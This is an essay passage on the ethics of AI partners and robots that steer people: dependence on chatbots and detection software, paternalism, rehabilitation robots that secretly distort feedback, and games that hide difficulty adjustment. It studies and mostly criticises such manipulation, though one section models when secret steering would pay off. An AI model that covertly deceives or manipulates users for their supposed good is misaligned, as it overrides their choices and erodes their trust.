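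Designers can therefore check whether the person set out to acquire the taste, whether the person can see the change as it happens, and whether the software makes it harder to stop, all without deciding whether jazz is worth loving. The person's beliefs about the process also matter. If a man wrongly thinks he keeps playing because he is improving, he can't redirect the change because he is mistaken about its cause.

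The boy at the piano is a harder case for this account, because he didn't choose the lessons and couldn't easily have refused them. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point rather than a complete theory, and names parenting and education as areas where she wants to test it. One reply is that children can't yet direct such changes, so adults have to begin some of them, and good teachers hand over control as soon as they can. That reply is a weaker defense of an AI partner whose users are adults. If its designers want someone to come to love music, they can offer lessons, explain what they hope will happen, and let the person decide each week whether to come back.

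## Reversibility and dependence

Reversibility covers three different abilities: resisting an influence as it happens, undoing the change afterwards, and leaving the partner that caused it. For example, someone who decides each week whether to go back to her music lessons is free to leave them, but she can't undo the change in how she hears music.

### Resisting, undoing and leaving

A nudge is supposed to be easy to resist. In *Salvaging the concept of nudge*, Saghai (2013) argues that this requires people to be able to notice the pressure and stop themselves from acting on it, without circumstances such as hurry, stress or tiredness making either much harder. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level meets these conditions, but a television advert that shows butterflies while a flat voice lists a drug's side effects does not, even though some viewers will manage to listen.

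De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, dispute that people must notice a nudge to resist it. They imagine a company whose boss secretly has expensive, unhealthy snacks placed at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks past them and picks something healthier. He resists the nudge easily without knowing about it, because he already knows what he wants. People without a settled aim lack this protection. Saghai accepts that his own test doesn't apply to them, since someone with no preference can't want to refuse.

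The three running cases come out differently on each kind of reversibility.

| | Resisting at the time | Undoing it afterwards | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that teaches its true weight | Hard, because she can't help feeling how it moves | Easy if the arm changes, since her estimate will follow | Hard if she needs the arm |
| Driverless car | Hard, because he has to brake at once | Possible if he tests what the car does | Hard, because he has to use the road |
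| Puzzle game | Unclear, because he may have no settled view about playing on | Unclear | Easy, because he can delete it |

The arm is the best candidate for a teacher, even though it does badly in two columns. Good arguments are also hard to resist, but Saghai replies that the force of an argument differs from pressure by the person making it, because the listener can still assess the reasons. Similarly, the woman can check the arm's weight whenever she pushes the joystick, so it matters less that she can't refuse the lesson. The game is the easiest partner to leave, but this doesn't help the man much because playing it has made him less inclined to leave.

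### Lessons that should last

One objection to counting reversibility in favour of an influence is that good teachers want their lessons to last. People who learn to read, for example, can't unlearn it, or look at a stop sign and see only shapes. If reversible changes were always better, a teacher whose pupils forgot their lessons would be better than one whose pupils remembered them.

The natural reply is that the person must remain able to revise what they learned, but need not be able to return to their earlier state. Reading easily passes this test, since a reader can look up the case against what she has read. The honest robot arm also passes, because the woman can still correct her estimate. Indoctrination fails because the person loses the ability to revise what they were taught.

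This reply is right about reading, but people need occasions to revise what they have learned as well as the ability to do so, and the commuter who always leaves a gap never gets such an occasion. Revising also takes effort. Someone who has typed for years on one keyboard layout can learn another, but will be slow for weeks. If an AI partner's designers chose the layout, they also chose how hard it would be to switch, and they may have had reasons of their own for making it hard.

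### A worse habit without any deception

Sometimes a person benefits from changing a habit only if the partner changes its habit too. Suppose a worker and a robot pass tools to each other all day. Passing on the right suits them better than passing on the left, but if they choose different sides, the tool falls.

| | Robot plays A | Robot plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Worker plays A | 10 each | 0 each |
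| Worker plays B | 0 each | 8 each |

Let p be the probability, in the worker's judgement, that the robot will play A. Playing A then earns her 10p on average, and playing B earns her 8(1 − p). She should play A only if

$$10p > 8(1-p), \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > \tfrac{8}{18} \approx 0.44$$

If the robot has always passed on the left, her p is close to zero, so she should keep left too, even if she knows that this earns her 2 points a round less than the better convention would. Each time she tries the right on her own, she loses 8 points. If the robot needed five such attempts before it followed her, she would lose 40 points and need another 20 rounds to recover them.

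Nobody has deceived her. She correctly believes that the robot will pass on the left, so the upkeep test for false beliefs would not detect a problem. Full disclosure wouldn't change her choice either, since she would still have the same reason to play B. The robot's behaviour keeps her playing B, and its designers can change that behaviour.

The robot could end the worse habit by switching to A first. Suppose the worker's estimate of p starts at zero and moves 30% of the way towards 1 each time the robot plays A. After two rounds it is 0.51, so she switches too. Each of them loses 16 points over those two rounds and recovers them over the next eight. A planner that looks ten rounds ahead or fewer therefore gains nothing by switching, even if its reward is exactly the worker's own score, and would keep her in the worse habit simply because its horizon is too short. The robot could avoid the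 dropped tools altogether by announcing that it will pass on the right from now on, as long as she thought the announcement at least 45% likely to be true.

A company might also prefer the worse convention. If every rival's robot passed on the right, workers trained to pass on the left would find rivals' robots clumsy at first, and their employers might put off changing suppliers. In this simple model, retraining takes two dropped tools, but a real motor habit could take much longer to change.

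### Movement skills after guidance stops

To test whether help has made people dependent in a troubling sense, the fair comparison is between how they do after it stops and how people do who never had it. Doing worse when help stops doesn't by itself show such dependence. A cyclist slows down when the motor on an electric bike cuts out, but this is troubling only if he is now slower than he would have been if he had never had a motor.

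Researchers who study movement have worried about dependence on feedback since 1984, when Salmoni and colleagues published the guidance hypothesis. It predicts that constant feedback improves people's performance during practice but leaves them worse at the skill later. According to *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, the proposed reason is that learners come to depend on the feedback and neglect other information, including what they can sense themselves, that would help them detect their errors.

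Textbooks treat the benefit of less frequent feedback as a basic principle, but the evidence for it is weak. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found that giving less feedback had no significant effect, either during practice or afterwards. They also concluded that the studies were severely underpowered (too small to detect a realistic effect reliably). A related analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimated the advantage of reduced feedback at 0.06 standard deviations immediately after practice and 0.21 about a day later. The difference between the two is in the predicted direction but could easily be chance (p = 0.47).

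Individual experiments disagree about whether less frequent feedback helps people learn. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practicing a balance task improved if they received feedback on 67% of their attempts, but not if they received it on every attempt. But in *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people who used sound feedback to learn to coordinate their arm joints remembered the movement better if they had heard the feedback on every attempt rather than on half of them.

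When a robot physically guides a limb, people adapt to the guiding forces as if these were part of the world, so their movements can go wrong when the forces disappear, according to *Haptic Guidance Needs to Be Intuitive Not Just Informative*. In *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, however, forces applied through a joystick helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair, perhaps by showing them when to begin a turn.

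In all these studies, the researchers chose what help to give to see how it would affect learning, so they were steering people deliberately. When people became dependent on the help, it was a side effect of an attempt to teach them.

### Pupils and adults who lose a chatbot

The evidence on chatbots is clearer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils took part over four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* compares the results with those of the pupils who had no AI.

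| | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

Both groups lost a large advantage when they no longer had the chatbot, but only the first group ended up doing worse than pupils who had never had one. The hints helped pupils solve more problems and did no harm, but they produced no measurable gain on the test.

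*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in adults after about 15 minutes. Participants solved fraction problems online, some with a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

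That first experiment had a flawed exclusion rule. The researchers removed anyone who solved too few of the early problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass using the chatbot's answers, so the chatbot group probably contained more weak participants. Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment with a short test beforehand and 585 people in the final sample. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

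How people used the chatbot seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. These groups had similar scores beforehand, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference. Some of the drop may also be a temporary loss of effort rather than a lasting loss of skill, because pay didn't depend on correct answers and the test came immediately after the chatbot was removed.

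Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes one of two 2026 school trials of software designed to hold back answers. The trial involved 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. In the AI classes, teachers used an AI tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. An outside organisation ran the tests, and teachers had instructions to use the tutor only in the set lessons, so the scores presumably reflect what pupils could do unaided. Pupils in the AI classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others. About 76% of the tutor's messages asked guiding questions, and only 2% gave a solution outright. Because teachers planned and led every lesson, the result doesn't show what the software would do by itself. The trial also didn't measure how much pupils remembered months later.

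*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Pupils who practised on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on the district's mathematics test, about as much as pupils gain from the same practice without AI. The typical pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. The trial therefore provides little evidence about dependence, because most pupils hardly used the tutor.

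The tutors in these trials were steering pupils, since their designers had them withhold answers so that pupils would learn. The clearest harm to unaided performance comes from the ordinary chatbot, which wasn't steering pupils. Nobody chose its answers for their effect on skill, and the loss of skill was a side effect.

### Doctors who lose a second pair of eyes

Software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy is meant to help with the patient on the table, not to steer doctors, but a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues suggested that it might erode their skill. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the software arrived, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate in examinations done without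 the software was 22.4%. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using the software. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

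| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

With differences between patients accounted for, neither group's results after the software was removed differed significantly from its results before the software was introduced. The less experienced doctors kept no measurable benefit from using it, but they also did not do measurably worse than when they started.

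These two studies are hard to reconcile fully. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with odds of finding a polyp from 24% lower to 12% higher after the software was withdrawn than before it was introduced. The Polish estimate was 31% lower, which is outside that range, but it also had a wide margin of error and used a different measure of success. The Polish doctors also worked in clinics that still used the software routinely, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Perhaps people pay less attention when help is usually available and recover once they know it is gone, but neither study tested that.

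Early training may be different again. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with detection software later did better on measures of quality.

### Partners that people can do without

The most familiar remedy is to fade the help, reducing it as the learner improves. In *Contextual Interference in Complex Bimanual Skill Learning Leads to Better Skill Persistence*, people learning a two-handed movement received feedback on 50% of their first 24 attempts at each version, 33% of the next 24 and 21% of the last 24. Winstein and Schmidt found in early experiments that fading helped people learn to move a lever in a set pattern. But in *Augmented feedback for manual wheelchair propulsion technique training*, people who received fading feedback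 improved only slightly more than people who received frequent feedback throughout, and the difference was not significant. Learners may need more help for longer with a skill as complex as pushing a wheelchair, which involves the whole arm and shoulder.

A robot arm's designers would therefore do better to reduce its help as the woman improves than on fixed dates. The software could reduce its share of control when her commands became accurate enough, and restore some of it if she began to struggle. A company that charges for assistance by the month has an incentive to reduce it slowly, which is a reason to publish the rules for reducing it.

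Fading should come with tests in which the assistance is off. People often can't tell whether they are improving, as the driver coaching study found, and performance with help can hide a loss of skill. A test a day or more later is more informative than one straight afterwards. Designers also need a trial with a comparison group to learn how people would have done without the partner. For a single user, a test before the first session at least provides a baseline for checking whether her skill has declined.

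Practice with varied partners counters habits that suit only one of them. If the tool-passing robot sometimes used the right, or the worker sometimes worked with a different robot, she would discover a better convention and be able to use it. Mixing versions of a task during practice seems to help skills persist, according to the title of the study of two-handed movement. But that study varied the task, not the partner, so the benefit for AI partners is still a guess.

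People don't always need to be able to manage alone. Many people depend on glasses, and nobody suggests gradually weakening the lenses to make them less dependent. If the woman will always need some assistance, withdrawing it to preserve her independence would fail her. She still has an interest in being able to leave the company that made the arm. A better test for her than switching off the assistance would be how quickly she could learn to use another manufacturer's arm, compared with someone who had never used one.

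## Steering people for their own good

The company would be treating the woman paternalistically if it gradually withdrew her assistance to make her independent when she would rather keep it. Paternalism means influencing someone for their own good without their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives a stricter definition: the act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person hasn't consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do them good. Threats and lies clearly count as interference, as does withholding information that someone has a right to, but a cigarette warning label doesn't.

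### Kinds of paternalism

Soft paternalists would interfere only to make sure a person is acting knowingly and voluntarily. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it may sometimes be right to stop him even then. Engineers could build an assistive arm on either principle. If its user reached for a pan of hot oil, the soft version would pause until she confirmed she meant to lift it, while the hard version would not lift it at all.

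Paternalists also disagree about whether they may interfere with people's ends or only with their means. Making someone wear a seat belt serves a goal she already has if she cares more about safety than convenience but never buckles up, whereas making a motorcyclist wear a helmet overrides his goal if he would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safer. Interfering with means is easier to defend in an AI partner, because its software may well contain better information than the woman has about how the arm moves, but no sensor can measure whether she ought to prefer a tidy kitchen to a quick breakfast.

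Designers can pass off interference with people's ends as interference with their means by claiming they have some further goal. Almost everyone wants to be healthy in some sense, so a household robot that hides a man's biscuits can seem to be helping him get what he wants. Yet he may like biscuits more than he minds the risk to his health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the same worry about nudges, whose supporters may wrongly assume that people prefer health to sugary drinks.

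### Why benefit isn't enough

The argument over nudges shows that people object even to manipulation that benefits them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class. The class opens up new careers and makes her better at reflecting critically on herself, so she is better able to run her own life. In another of the entry's cases, mentioned earlier, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner, and her friend manipulates her into not going back.

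One view is that such influence supports autonomy, so there is nothing wrong with it. The friend, for example, is defending a decision the woman made for herself. A more moderate view is that the manipulation briefly undermines her autonomy but strengthens it overall. That would explain why the friend may be right to act and why an honest method would have been better. People who think it is wrong to undermine someone's autonomy, even to give them more of it later, will still object.

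Massimo Renzo objects to both views. He claims that manipulators use people's reasoning for their own ends. The friend may look like an exception, because she wants only what the woman wants. Renzo replies that the friend does have an end, which is for the woman to achieve her goal. He adds that the woman is no longer free to choose whether and how to pursue that goal. "I am still imposing my end on you," he writes of such cases.

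Having a goal for someone can't be the whole problem, since a friend who spent all evening openly arguing with the woman would have the same goal. But she can answer an argument. She may be giving in to loneliness, or she may have reconsidered for reasons of her own, and the two can look alike from outside. A friend may find out which by talking to her, but one who manipulates her has already assumed the answer. The teacher assumes even more, because the student had made no decision for him to defend. The teacher chose which options to give her and how much of her time to spend on them.

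An AI partner that holds someone to a plan is like the friend if the person made the plan, and like the teacher if the designers did.

### Rehabilitation robots that distort feedback

After a stroke, therapists often teach patients movements that compensate for a weak hand. Many patients keep using these movements after the hand has regained some ability. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* (Matsuoka, Brewer and Klatzky, 2007) attributes this to entrenched habits, to tasks seeming harder than before, and to traits such as fear of failure. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Feedback Distortion for Rehabilitation* suggests that a long period without improvement may also discourage patients from attempting anything beyond their usual level.

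The researchers addressed this by changing what patients see. Suppose a patient presses a finger against a robot, and a bar on the screen fills when the force reaches 10 newtons. The software then rescales the bar to fill at 11 newtons, and later at 12. A patient trying only to match yesterday's performance presses harder without knowing it. *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* calls this "a disguised progression of performance goals".

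To keep the change hidden, the researchers had to find out how much distortion people notice. In *The Tolerance for Visual Feedback Distortions in a Virtual Environment*, people couldn't reliably tell that the display was inaccurate until the distortion reached 36%. *Feedback Distortion to Overcome Learned Nonuse* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2003) then showed that people without impairments would move further and press harder without noticing the distortion.

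Older and impaired people were easier to mislead. *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired* (Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka, 2004) measured the just noticeable difference for force, roughly the smallest change a person can detect. It was 31% for elderly people and 46% for one person with a motor impairment, both higher than for young people. Distortion based on these limits led the elderly group to press 72.5% harder and the impaired person to press 97.7% harder. Those increases are more than double the limits, but software that raises the distortion gradually can take people well past what they would notice in a single step.

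The display also changed how hard the work felt. *Perceptual Limits* reports that what people saw, even when distorted, accounted for 99% of the variance in their ratings of effort.

There is little evidence that distorting visual feedback helps patients recover. Brewer (2006), in *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment*, tried it on three people with long-standing effects of stroke or brain injury. All three did better than their assessment at the start of each session had predicted, and all had better function after the study. But three patients are too few to show that the distortion, rather than the practice, caused the improvement.

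Matsuoka and colleagues later tested a different distortion on 51 able-bodied people. Participants moved a finger and thumb, or in some groups only the thumb, to follow a moving line on a screen. In some blocks of trials, the software made a digit's error look 20% larger than it was and inflated the score shown after each attempt by the same amount. When the distortion switched from the index finger to the thumb, the thumb improved more than it did in a group with accurate feedback, while the index finger improved less. In this task, the false feedback redirected people's improvement but didn't make them learn faster overall.

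### Would consent repair the deception?

Patients generally want to regain the use of their hands, so the distortion interferes with their means rather than their ends. Some patients are wrong about what they can do, and soft paternalism would allow a therapist to correct that mistake but not to add another. This display adds one, because a patient who presses with 12 newtons and believes it was 10 now underestimates their own strength. The robot arm that exaggerates its lag, by contrast, leaves the woman with a more accurate belief than she started with.

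A therapist could correct that by showing the true figures at the end of each session. Patients who learn that they have been pressing 20% harder than the screen showed would have good evidence that they can do more than they feared.

In early tests of the method, people's movements kept following the distorted display even when they had heard beforehand that it might be inaccurate, so telling patients about the distortion may not lead them to discount the display. Therapists could therefore ask for general consent before treatment starts, explaining that the screen will sometimes understate the patient's effort, that they won't say when, and that they will reveal the true figures afterwards. With that agreement, the treatment would no longer be paternalistic. Similarly, a patient who has agreed to a trial in which some pills are inert has much less to complain about than one whose doctor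 secretly prescribes a placebo, even if both feel better.

Prior consent works only for patients who can understand the explanation and remember it, which some people with brain injuries can't. Consent also doesn't make the distortion safe. People use their sense of effort to decide when to stop, and here that sense depends on what the screen shows, so a therapist would have to set a maximum force in advance and watch for pain and fatigue. These precautions are more important because the EU's ban on manipulative AI allows lawful rehabilitation.

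### Coaching exercise and medication

Some rehabilitation robots can get people to work without misleading them. In *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort*, Secoli, Milot and colleagues (2011) studied how visual distraction and sound affect patients' effort as they track a target with robotic help. A sound that signals real errors gives a patient a true reason to try harder.

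If a coach uses words, its designers may be tempted to program it to give false encouragement. Inon says that as a new teacher he told pupils he was sure they could do something when he wasn't sure at all. He also pretended that exams mattered more than he thought they did, and felt more like a salesman than an educator. He proposes judging well-meant manipulation by its consequences, its effect on what both sides understand, and whether it breaches trust.

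Suppose a chatbot is coaching a woman after a hip operation, and her longest walk so far is 250 metres. It tells her that she can certainly manage the 400 metres to the shop. If she gets there, the outcome is good, but she has learned to rely on a forecast that had no basis. If she has to sit down halfway, she has a reason to distrust the chatbot's next piece of advice, which might be about a symptom. The chatbot could instead tell her that she walked 200 metres on Monday and 250 today. This may motivate her less, but she can use it to plan her walks and judge whether the shop is within reach.

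How a robot should respond when someone isn't taking their medication depends on the reason. A man who forgets his blood-pressure tablets will probably welcome a reminder. If he skips them because they make him dizzy, he is weighing the dizziness against the risk of a stroke, and a robot that exaggerated the risk would be trying to make that choice for him. It would do better to ask why he skipped the tablet and suggest telling his doctor about the dizziness, since a different drug might suit him.

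### Robots that make their owners kinder

In *Robotic Nudges*, Borenstein and Arkin consider robots that would steer their owners to benefit someone else. In one example, a child has been sitting alone in front of the television for a long time while a parent works, and the robot taps the parent to draw attention to the child. They don't count such nudges as paternalism, because the person the robot influences is not the main beneficiary. The tap might well offend the parent, who could take it as an accusation of bad parenting.

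*Nudging for Good*, by Borenstein and Arkin, describes ways a robot could influence its owner's behavior. The robot could suggest donating to a heart charity because the owner's family has a history of heart disease, and it could look sad if the owner didn't give and cheer up if they did. It could also change its posture and object aloud when the owner used a slur. Borenstein and Arkin do not simply recommend these designs; they also ask who would decide what is good for society.

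The child's case is the easiest to defend. Parents owe their children attention, and the tap alerts the parent to something they can check by looking up. No particular charity has a comparable claim on the owner's money. The sad face is also more manipulative than the tap, because it makes refusing uncomfortable without giving any reason to donate. Since the robot isn't disappointed, any guilt about letting it down rests on a false impression.

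Some owners would want such a robot. Someone who has resolved to be more generous could switch on the reminders and choose the causes, and the robot would then be helping them pursue their own goal. Borenstein and Arkin note that a robot's design could let users choose which behaviours to permit, which nobody can do with a human companion. Without that choice, the robot would be trying to change its owner's goals for other people's benefit, and the owner could fairly question its right to do so.

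They also think that what a robot may do should depend partly on how familiar it is with the user, since parents may reward a child for behaving well when a stranger may not. Many philosophers similarly hold that paternalism is less wrong between people who are close. Bengtson and Midtgaard, in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships*, argue that the usual reasons given for this view, including shared projects and better knowledge of the other person, don't justify it. If they are right, a companion robot wouldn't be entitled to steer its owner just because it had collected years of data about them.

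### Speed assistance in European cars

Since July 2024, European Union rules have required new cars to have intelligent speed assistance. The system determines the speed limit from road signs, digital maps or both, and alerts the driver when the car exceeds it, for instance with a sound or by making the accelerator pedal push back. The driver can press through the resistance or switch the system off, but it turns back on the next time the car starts.

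The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a nudge in which road engineers paint the lane lines closer together on a sharp bend. This gives drivers the illusion that they are going faster than they are, so they slow down. Like speed assistance, the nudge is well meant, and the bend is a good reason to slow down. But the painted lines work by misleading the driver, while speed assistance gives her true information that she can check against the next sign.

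Speed assistance is only partly paternalistic, since it also protects pedestrians and other drivers. It also doesn't require a judgment about what is good for the driver, because the law has already set the limit. Buyers of new cars never individually agreed to the system, and having it turn back on at every start takes advantage of people's tendency to leave settings alone. Still, it does this openly, and drivers who object can turn it off each time they start the car.

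The override also limits the damage when the software is wrong. If the camera picks up a 30 km/h sign meant for a side road, the driver can see the mistake and keep their speed.

### When the partner is wrong about someone's good

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation and paternalistic coercion are bad for people's welfare because they replace the choices of those whose lives are at stake with those of outsiders, who probably lack critical information. Unlike most outsiders, an AI partner may have far better data than the person does on their grip force or blood pressure, but it may have almost none on what they would give up to improve either.

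Being able to override the partner makes its mistakes less costly, but people will also reject some good advice. Suppose that steering someone is worth 10 points to them when the partner is right about their good and costs them 40 when it is wrong. If the steering is secret, it always takes effect. If it is open, suppose the person blocks three quarters of the mistakes but also a quarter of the good advice. The average results are:

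| How often the partner is right | Secret steering | Open steering |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −5.0 | +2.3 |
| 90% | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| 95% | +7.5 | +6.6 |

With these invented figures, secrecy produces more benefit only if the partner is right more than about 92% of the time. So the risk of error doesn't rule out secret steering in every case, and someone who objects to it even when the partner is right 95% of the time must appeal to something other than welfare. But the estimate of how often the partner is right will usually come from the company that makes it, which has an incentive to be optimistic.

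Designers may also overestimate their AI partner's accuracy if they treat every disagreement as the person's mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who describe many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire suggests that they do so because they find the resulting purchases irrational, and accuses them of "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer". Designers would make the same kind of inference if they built software to treat anyone who skips an exercise as unmotivated, when the person may have a night shift to work.

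Secret steering can also hide the evidence that it has gone wrong. Imagine a patient who presses lightly because his wrist hurts, but the software treats this as a lack of confidence. It stretches the scale on the screen, and he presses harder. He still rates his effort as low because his ratings follow the screen, so he seems to be improving comfortably. If a therapist had told him about the distortion and asked why he was holding back, he could have mentioned his wrist.

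## Games that adapt to the player

A patient may feel deceived if he finds out that the screen showed less effort than he was making. A poker player has no such complaint about an opponent's bluff, because she chose to play a game that includes bluffing. This is true even if her opponent is a program that chose the bluff by predicting what it would make her believe.

### What players agree to

Suppose a poker site dealt better cards to anyone who seemed about to log off. The players agreed to let one another bluff, which is within the rules, but they didn't agree to let the site choose the cards, which changes the rules without their knowledge. Even the player who gets the better cards has reason to complain, because she will mistakenly attribute her winning streak to luck or skill.

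The agreement also doesn't cover how long she plays. Her opponent may trick her into folding, but deciding whether to play another hand isn't a move in poker. She bases that decision on how much she is enjoying herself and when she has to get up, and she never gave anyone permission to mislead her about either.

Single-player games are harder to judge because their designers routinely hide things, and players want them to. People playing a horror game, for example, don't want to know what is behind a door before they open it. One could argue that these players have agreed to whatever the designer thinks will make the game enjoyable, including secret help.

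That is plausible for the monster behind the door, since players expect surprises, but less so when they treat the result as a measure of their own ability. The man with the puzzle game thinks he has finally figured out the level, when the software gave him an easier board. Someone who has spent a week trying to win the last fight might care a great deal that it became easier, though someone who plays for the story might not. The software can't distinguish these players, but it could include a question at the start. Children are less able to answer meaningfully, and the EU's ban on manipulative AI specifically protects them.

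### How difficulty adjustment works

Many games let players choose between easy, medium and hard before they begin. With dynamic difficulty adjustment, the software keeps adjusting the difficulty during play. Hunicke and Chapman's *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* describes Hamlet, a system they built using the engine of the shooting game Half-Life. It looks for players who are "flailing", meaning they repeatedly run short of what they need to get through a fight.

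Hamlet begins by recording how much damage the player takes from moment to moment. From this it gets an average, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the damage varies. If each moment is independent of the last, the total damage over the next t moments roughly follows a bell curve. The software can then work out the probability that this damage will exceed the player's remaining health, z:

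$$P = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - \mu t}{\sigma\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Suppose a player has 45 points of health and loses 3 per second on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Over the next ten seconds she can expect to lose 30 points, and she has a 17% chance of losing more than 45. A health pack worth 15 points would cut that chance to 3%. Making her enemies less accurate, so that she loses only 2 points per second, would cut it to 6%.

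Hamlet's designers distinguish between changing enemies who are already attacking and changing those who have yet to appear. Changing active enemies has a more predictable effect, but players are more likely to notice it. The decision to intervene also depends on how often the player has died at that point and how often the software has already helped. One policy aims to keep players at about half health. Another, for experienced players, keeps them at 15% or 20% health for most of the game. Hunicke and Chapman wanted the changes to be as seamless as possible. They planned to test the system on players wearing heart-rate monitors, but the paper reports no results from players.

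Racing games often use a simpler method, slowing the computer's cars when they are ahead and speeding them up when they are behind. Suppose the computer's car drives at 50 metres per second, plus 0.1 for every metre by which the player leads, or minus 0.1 for every metre by which the player trails. A player who averages 48 metres per second will settle about 20 metres behind it, and one who averages 52 will settle about 20 metres ahead. Against a car with a fixed speed of 50, they would be 200 metres behind and 200 metres ahead after 100 seconds. The adjustment gives both players a close race but hides most of the difference in their speeds.

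### Enjoyment and learning

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *Adaptation in Digital Games*, raise the concern that a challenge tailored to the player may be a watered-down one. They tested a countdown timer that sped up or slowed down based on the player's performance. Players didn't know about the adjustment, but they felt more immersed than players with an ordinary timer.

It is less clear whether such adjustment helps people learn. According to *AI-Enabled Serious Games* (2026), the systems that came out of commercial games could respond within seconds but had no explicit model of what the player knew. They were designed for engagement and satisfaction rather than lasting skill. The same feedback loop could be used for teaching, as it is when a driving coach finds the skill a student is ready to practise, but only if designers make lasting skill the goal.

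Hidden adjustment can also make it harder for players to judge their progress. *Atari Games Challenge* (2026) distinguishes objective difficulty, the player's probability of failing, from subjective difficulty, the player's own view of how they did. If software holds everyone's success rate at 50%, a player who improves will still win half the time and would see the improvement only if the game showed how difficult it had become.

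### When players only think the game adapts

Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, tested how people respond when they are told that a game adapts to them but it doesn't. They had 21 people play the survival game *Don't Starve* twice, for 20 minutes each time. Before one session, they told each player that the game would adapt to their skill. Both sessions actually used randomly generated worlds. Players scored 119.9 on an immersion questionnaire after the supposedly adaptive session and 111.9 after the other (p = 0.011).

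The players also believed they had noticed the adaptation. One wrote that it seemed to "present me with resources as needed", while another thought it was there "to make me adapt fast or die". Eleven found the supposedly adaptive session harder, and ten found it easier. All of them were surprised to learn that the game had not adapted to them.

People who play two sessions and know that one is special may look for differences or want to please the researchers. In a second experiment, 40 new people therefore played only once, and half were told about the adaptation. The gap was about the same, 124.2 against 116.0 (p = 0.019). *The placebo effect of artificial intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction (HCI)* describes two larger experiments, with 369 and 100 people, in which participants solved word puzzles and some believed that an adaptive AI was supporting them. Those who believed this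 expected to perform better, and still expected it after finishing, although nobody had received any support.

A game that really adapts might disappoint players who know that it does. Denisova and Cairns (2019) tested this in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games*. They had 120 people spend about 90 seconds shooting zombie toys, half with an ordinary timer and half with one that adapted to their score. Within each half, they told a third of the players nothing about adaptation, a third only that the timer adapted, and a third how it worked.

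The adaptive timer increased immersion, and so did a full explanation of it, whether or not the explanation was true. Telling people about the timer didn't measurably reduce its benefit. In a second experiment with 60 people, a different game and longer sessions, people again felt more immersed when they had been told about the adaptation.

These results weaken the case for secrecy. *Too Hard, Too Easy, Just Right* (2026), a paper on training firefighters in virtual reality, reports that early researchers of difficulty adjustment wanted it to be unobtrusive, fair and consistent with the user's agency. A game can adjust difficulty unobtrusively without hiding anything important if it tells players at the start that it does this, lets them turn it off, and makes each change too smoothly for them to notice.

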